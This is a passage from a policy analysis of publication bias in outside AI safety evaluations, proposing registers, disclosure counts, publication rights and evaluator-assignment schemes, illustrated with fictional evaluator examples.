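A better design would use the same evaluator both times. METR, for example, could test a model before release under an agreement with the developer, then repeat the same tests on the public version and publish the results without asking permission. This would remove differences in skill and method, though not differences in safeguards. The Gujarat experiment had a similar advantage, because some audit firms worked under both the old system and the new one.

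Comparing the two reports would detect the effect of consent but not of self-censorship, because an evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has the same reason to be tactful in both. To detect self-censorship, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with an evaluator that wanted nothing from the developer.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison for safety findings. EvalEval's figures come closest, but they cover benchmark scores and do not separate results that needed a developer's consent from those that did not.

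### Late and leaked findings

Some findings become public long after the test, through a leak, a lawsuit or an evaluator's later work. If the late findings were much worse than those published promptly, this would suggest that someone had held back the bad ones.

Leaked findings are poor evidence on their own, because people rarely risk leaking a reassuring result. Ten leaked adverse reports would show that ten adverse findings had been kept private, but not that favourable findings were more likely to be published. A complete set of files, such as one that a court orders a company to hand over, would be much more useful, because nobody would have chosen the files for being interesting.

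Findings can also be published late for harmless reasons. An evaluator may wait for the developer to repair a flaw, which delays only adverse findings. Difficult tests take longer to run and check, and they may be the most likely to reveal something serious. Adverse findings would then appear later on average even if every finding was eventually published. Researchers could allow for this by following each test for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and counting the results still unpublished at the end.

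The evidence so far consists only of individual cases, such as UK AISI's internal results from 2025 and METR's early work on GPT-4. Neither shows that bad results took longer to come out than good ones, and nobody appears to have collected enough cases to compare.

### Evaluators' private records

Evaluators already have most of the information that outsiders lack. Suppose Millrace, the fictional evaluator, counts 24 adverse findings in its files, of which it published 12, and 36 favourable ones, of which it published 30. It published 50 per cent of its adverse findings and 83 per cent of its favourable ones, so its public record is 29 per cent adverse, while its files are 40 per cent adverse. These four totals are enough to measure the bias without revealing how a model works.

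The totals come from Millrace's files, so they omit any criticism that its staff never wrote down. Softened findings would also distort them. If Millrace had reworded four of its 12 unpublished adverse findings to seem favourable and published them, its files would show 12 of 20 adverse findings published and 34 of 40 favourable ones. The publication rate for adverse findings would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and Millrace would look less biased because it had softened more of its findings. To prevent this, someone from outside would have to classify the findings from the original test results.

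If an evaluator works with only two developers and announces that it has one unpublished adverse finding, both developers will come under suspicion. Several evaluators could avoid this by giving their counts of unpublished adverse findings to an outside body that published only the combined total. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a related system in which an oversight body would receive evaluators' full reports and others would receive anonymous insights drawn from many evaluations.

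An evaluator's own secrecy rules could also make such totals harder to compile. At METR, someone would need special permission to review all the files. METR and the other leading evaluators do not appear to have published such totals. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations does not include their results.

A narrower version of this test compares one private document with its public counterpart. METR has done this for Anthropic's own risk reports, with mixed results, but not for an outside evaluator's findings.

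METR could now make the same comparison between its own *Frontier Risk Report* and the four private reports behind it. A reviewer with access to all five could count the adverse and favourable findings in the private reports and check how many of each appear in the public one. The public report was shorter and covered the whole industry, so METR would have left out some findings for lack of space or relevance, but that should affect favourable findings as well as adverse ones.

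### Results that fall just short of a limit

In Gujarat, suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Researchers could also look for a similar cluster of AI safety results just below the level at which a developer has promised to take extra precautions.

This test would require numerical limits, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack them. Where a limit exists, accurate results could still cluster just below it, because a developer might improve its safeguards until the model passes and then stop. For an unreleased model, outsiders would need the developer's help to check. There is no sign that anyone has tried this test on AI evaluations.

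## Rules that would show which findings are missing

A researcher who wants to compare published AI tests with unpublished ones has to piece together a list of tests from scattered, incomplete information. Developers and evaluators could make this much easier by recording each test as it happens and agreeing in advance who may publish what. A few such rules are already law or regular practice, but most are still proposals.

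### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all regulate the largest AI developers, but none of them requires anyone to publish an outside evaluator's full report.

| Rule | Must outsiders test the model? | What must the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions, if the developer has signed | A summary of its report on the model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
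| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | A summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets developers use their own staff. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code, which developers can sign as one way to show they comply with the Act.

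A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no outside evaluator tested the model, it explains why an exception applied. The AI Office can therefore learn which models had no outside testing, much as the FDA knows which drug trials took place, but the public sees only the summary.

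SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, even if they weren't involved at all. That helps readers tell untested models from tested ones. But the law doesn't require the company to name the evaluators or reproduce their findings, so "external experts took part in testing" might be enough. The company covers models it keeps for its own use in separate summaries, which go to the state's emergency services office and not to the public.

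More rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans.

### A register opened before the results

A public register would list each engagement when the contract is signed. Each entry would give the developer, the evaluator, the model, the main questions and the date the result is due. If that date passed without a result, readers would know that one was missing. In the earlier example of 100 models, the chance that silence about a model meant an adverse result rose from 14 to 56 per cent once readers had a list of tests. Readers could also compare the report with the questions recorded in advance and see whether any had been replaced, which is how researchers caught the recast antidepressant trials.

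Nobody appears to run such a register for AI models. The obvious objection is that it would reveal unreleased products. METR's secrecy rules, for example, would not allow entries that included names.

A sealed entry could answer most of this objection. Millrace, the fictional evaluator, would write its entry, add a long random number and run the text through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code. It would publish only the code. Nobody could work out the text from the code, but if Millrace later changed a word, the code would no longer match. Millrace would publish the entry and the number when Corran released the model, or after a year if Corran never did. If Millrace missed the deadline, everyone could see that the code had no published entry.

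The timing of a code could still help identify the client, particularly if an evaluator has only two. The register could reduce this risk by publishing codes in quarterly batches. Contracts would also have to allow registration, since OpenAI's sample clauses make even the terms of an agreement confidential.

Enforcement is harder, because a register shows only the tests that somebody enters. A disclosure rule may achieve little when outsiders can't tell who has to comply, as New York's hiring law suggests. Medical journals could refuse to print unregistered trials, but a developer publishes its own system card, so no editor can turn away an unregistered test. Evaluators could refuse unregistered work, but those most willing to do so are probably not the ones readers need to worry about.

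### Yearly counts from both sides

A yearly count would take less work. Each evaluator and each developer would publish how many engagements it started, how many it finished and how many it reported in full, without having to describe any model or result.

Developers' and evaluators' counts of their engagements can be checked against each other. If developers report 30 engagements in a year and evaluators report 36, at least six are missing from the developers' figures. An engagement that both sides left out would still be missed, but each would risk the other reporting it. Both would need to define an engagement the same way.

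The nearest existing example is CAISI's announcement that it has completed more than 40 evaluations. This is a single running total that does not separate published from unpublished work, and no developer has published a corresponding figure.

Small evaluators have the best reason to object to reporting how many of their engagements went unpublished, because a count of one may identify their only client. An outside body could combine several evaluators' counts before publishing them. Readers would then see how much was missing across the industry, but not whose results were missing.

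### Leaving before the findings arrive

The silent exit rule in METR's 2026 pilot let companies withdraw without being named, even after they had read their private reports. An evaluator could remove most of the resulting bias, and keep most of the rule's appeal to companies, by allowing silent exit only until it delivers its first findings. The public report would name any company that left after that.

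The early exits would do little harm to the record because they couldn't depend on results that nobody had seen yet. A company might still guess from the evaluator's questions that the results would be bad and leave the day before the deadline. An earlier deadline, such as the first day of testing, would make that harder.

A weaker rule would require the evaluator to state how many companies began the evaluation and how many finished. If five began and four finished, readers would know one result was missing but not whose, and they might suspect a company that never joined.

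Either rule could deter some participants. METR had a reason to offer silent exit when the process was untried and it needed good relations, but that reason weakens as outside assessment becomes common. By September 2026 the leaders of several developers were publicly calling for evaluators to work inside their companies, so it would be odd for them to insist on keeping their agreement to an assessment secret.

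### A right to publish the verdict

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, but rarely to withhold an evaluator's overall conclusion. A contract could therefore let the developer redact secrets while giving the evaluator an unconditional right to publish its overall conclusion. The contract would have to state that conclusions are not confidential information, even if they rest on confidential evidence. METR lacked this protection in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

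METR now has a separate approach for projects "that the public might rely on to understand risks". For its November study of Anthropic, METR got terms that let the company redact the study but not veto it.

Other evaluators want similar terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter that calls for full editorial control, narrower nondisclosure agreements and the release of evidence as well as findings. Under its terms, developers could redact material only for limited reasons, including security, privacy and critical interests in intellectual property. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are among the signatories, but the letter is not binding. Its exception for intellectual property might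 also have allowed most of Anthropic's cuts in November.

Cotra's objection to verdicts without evidence applies here too. She thinks the science of loss of control is too young for outsiders to accept an evaluator's judgement as they might a financial auditor's, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly answers this by proposing that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the outcome publicly. "This monitoring claim failed" is more useful to a reader than "we judge the risk to be low". But Cotra points out that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. A right to publish the verdict would prevent an adverse conclusion from going unreported, though readers might still be unable to tell whether it was correct.

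### A deadline for the developer's review

A developer that can't block a report may still delay it until people have lost interest. A contract can prevent this by letting the evaluator publish unless the developer objects on agreed grounds within a fixed period.

Under the EU Code, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to models already on the market. A signatory may not delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 working days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This is the Code's strongest protection for publication, but it covers only research after release. An evaluator hired to test an unreleased model still depends on its contract for the right to publish.

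Thirty working days, or about six weeks, may be too short to repair a difficult flaw, which is why the exception exists. It may also be too long for a buyer choosing a model in the first month after its release. An evaluator could publish the verdict at once and hold back the method until the repair is finished. A developer could still call every embarrassing finding a security risk, but that would be harder to do repeatedly if it had to give its reason in writing to a regulator or another outsider.

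### Stating whether the redactions mattered

Readers can interpret a redacted report better if they know how much is missing and whether it would change their minds. The evaluator could mark every cut, give the general reason for it and state which conclusions relied on the missing material. This would take almost no effort. METR did not mark every cut in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

SB 53 already has a version of this rule for developers' own documents. A company that redacts one must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports that outside evaluators write. If it did, investigators could later compare the redacted report with the full text.

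A redaction statement may be unreliable because an evaluator that hopes to be given access again has a reason to call a cut unimportant. The evaluator may also be honestly mistaken, since an outside expert might notice something in the missing data that it overlooked. A second reader who can see both the full and redacted reports would help with both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would have evaluators publish redacted reports and give the full ones to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then object if the public version was misleading. The board is less likely to object because it answers to the company's shareholders.

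### Standard forms: AEF-1 and audit cards

Two existing forms would make published reports easier to compare. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test, that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that evaluators complete a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. METR included the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and the AI Evaluator Forum also counts Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

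Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. He cites METR's own disclosures, which show that a member of its November team was discussing a job with Anthropic. The team could still answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

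Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor owns. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic influences Goodfire's work, but a reader of a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

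A few more questions could easily close these gaps. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that AEF-1 can't address the incentive to secure future access, is more serious. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but every other evaluator of unreleased models could say the same, and readers still wouldn't know what the evaluator left out.

Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, cover more of the test itself. A card has an entry for each of the nine aspects in their survey of 20 evaluation reports, including who the evaluators were and how they were chosen and paid. Evaluators can put this information in a system card or an ordinary report instead of a separate document, and they can describe their staff anonymously.

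Evaluators get credit on a card for being open about weak practice. In the survey, an evaluator that explained why nobody had reviewed its work could get full marks for that item. The survey's very low scores for access and payment suggest the cards would add a good deal. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including company policies and laws, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

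The main drawback is that the forms take time, and evaluators have little of it before a release. Neither form can reveal an engagement that produced no report, because evaluators fill one in only when they write a report. They could add two lines to either form, giving the number of other versions they tested and the number of findings they left out.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

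Having a third party assign evaluators would directly address the repeat-access incentive. A developer would ask an independent body for an evaluation, and the body would choose a qualified evaluator, perhaps at random. If four evaluators were equally qualified, each could expect a quarter of the work regardless of what it wrote about the developer. The added risk of exclusion after an adverse claim, q in the earlier formula, would fall to zero. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that such a system can work, although it also changed how auditors were paid and checked.

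No system exists for showing which findings about advanced AI models are missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation, funding and independence, on the grounds that companies either evaluate their own systems or select the outsiders who do. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from seeking out a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between evaluators and developers.

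The best objection to assigning evaluators by lottery is that there are too few of them. A lottery changes little where only two or three organisations can test for a particular danger, and it might send a biological question to a team that specialises in testing for deception. The body running the lottery could draw lots separately for each subject and let a developer reject an evaluator for a stated conflict of interest. It would also need to set the terms of access, because a developer could punish an assigned evaluator by answering its questions slowly.

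Pooled funding solves a smaller problem, since developers would still control access. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the common fund's first money. Because the Forum is the developers' own industry body, the companies might together favour evaluators that were lenient with all of them. Independent trustees could reduce this risk, but only if the developers couldn't stop paying when they disliked the results.

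### Access that a developer cannot withdraw

A long contract can guarantee future engagements. In the earlier example, all Millrace's future work with Corran was worth four engagements, and Millrace dropped any claim worth less than 1 that carried a one-in-four risk of exclusion. If a contract guaranteed the next four engagements, Millrace would risk losing only the later ones. They are worth 4 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.6, so the threshold falls to about 0.4. Millrace would now publish the finding about the repaired filters, which it valued at 0.8.

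The threshold rises back to 1 as the end of the contract and its possible renewal approach. A fixed, non-renewable term would avoid this. It would also fit with the advice of Charnock and colleagues. They recommend rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company, and writing access rights into the agreement so that the company can't cut off a review when it finds something worrying. The drawback is lost experience, because an evaluator that has spent three years learning a developer's systems would have to hand over to one that hasn't.

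A contract also can't guarantee that a developer will sign another one with any evaluator, but a law can require the developer to give access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when it lacks enough information to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate serious risks. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

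An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need the developer's goodwill. But the Act protects confidential information and doesn't require the Commission to publish the expert's findings, so the appointment guarantees testing but not publication. An evaluator might also become eager to please the Commission. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should qualify and what independence should mean.

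Most evaluators have no such backing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise that companies will not act against good-faith testing. The EU Code includes one for evaluators who study released models. Signatories agree not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as protecting users' data. This commitment would be hard to enforce against a developer that invited a different evaluator next time.

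### Would developers invite fewer evaluators?

The most common objection to all these rules is that developers would invite fewer outside evaluators. A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose an outside test is worth 2 to a developer after expenses, because it finds flaws and reassures customers, and the developer loses 5 if an adverse finding is published. If 40 per cent of adverse findings become public, even a developer that is certain of one expects to lose 2 and so breaks even. If all of them become public, a developer gains from a test only when it thinks the chance of an adverse finding is below 40 per cent.

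In the 100-model example, evaluators tested 50 models and 15 had adverse results, six of which became public. Suppose that 40 of the tested models each had a 20 per cent chance of an adverse result and the other ten each had a 70 per cent chance. Suppose also that the developers knew this. On average, the first group produces eight adverse results and the second produces seven.

| | Tests | Adverse results found | Adverse results published |
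|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| Full publication, voluntary testing | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Full publication, compulsory testing | 50 | 15 | 15 |

When testing is voluntary, the duty to publish drives away the developers of the ten riskiest models. The public learns of two more adverse findings, but outsiders miss seven problems, and the developers lose the chance to fix them. The objection is therefore right about voluntary access, at least when developers can predict their results and nobody notices that they have stopped inviting evaluators.

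If people do notice that developers have gone untested, those developers lose something by staying away. The ten developers would come back if they lost more than 1.5 by going untested, because a test with a 70 per cent chance of a bad result brings them an average loss of 3.5 and a benefit of 2. Losing customers could be enough to bring them back, and so could a fine. This is a reason to introduce registers and counts before stricter publication duties. California's disclosure rule already helps a little.

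Publication may also harm developers less than the objection assumes. The Belfer Center study found that governments or other policymakers had documented some use of only 40 of its 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action. If adverse findings have so few policy consequences, developers have less reason to fear them, though they may still worry about headlines and lawsuits.

Events in 2026 don't support the strongest version of the objection either. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR deeper access and gave up its power to veto METR's conclusions. In September, according to Apollo Research, developers of the most advanced models committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But these companies were under heavy public pressure after a series of incidents, and those most willing to accept scrutiny probably moved first. Their conduct is therefore weak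 evidence of what a more reluctant developer would do under less pressure.

A legal duty to test removes the objection only if avoiding the duty is expensive. The duty must also specify the depth of testing, or a developer could comply by giving a lenient evaluator two days with a heavily restricted model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The paper proposes three levels of access, from sending prompts and reading the answers to full access to the model's internal workings, with deeper access for models that represent a larger advance.

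Deeper access takes up developers' staff time and increases the risk of leaks, so a law that demanded the deepest level for every minor update would waste money and scarce evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of the opposite failure, a badly designed system that protects AI companies more than the people their products affect. A compulsory but shallow test could do that, because the developer could say it had passed.

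If a duty to test and publish begins when a model goes on sale, developers can avoid it by keeping the model for their own use. To close that gap, a law would have to apply once a company's staff start to rely on the model, and the register would need sealed entries for models the public might never see.
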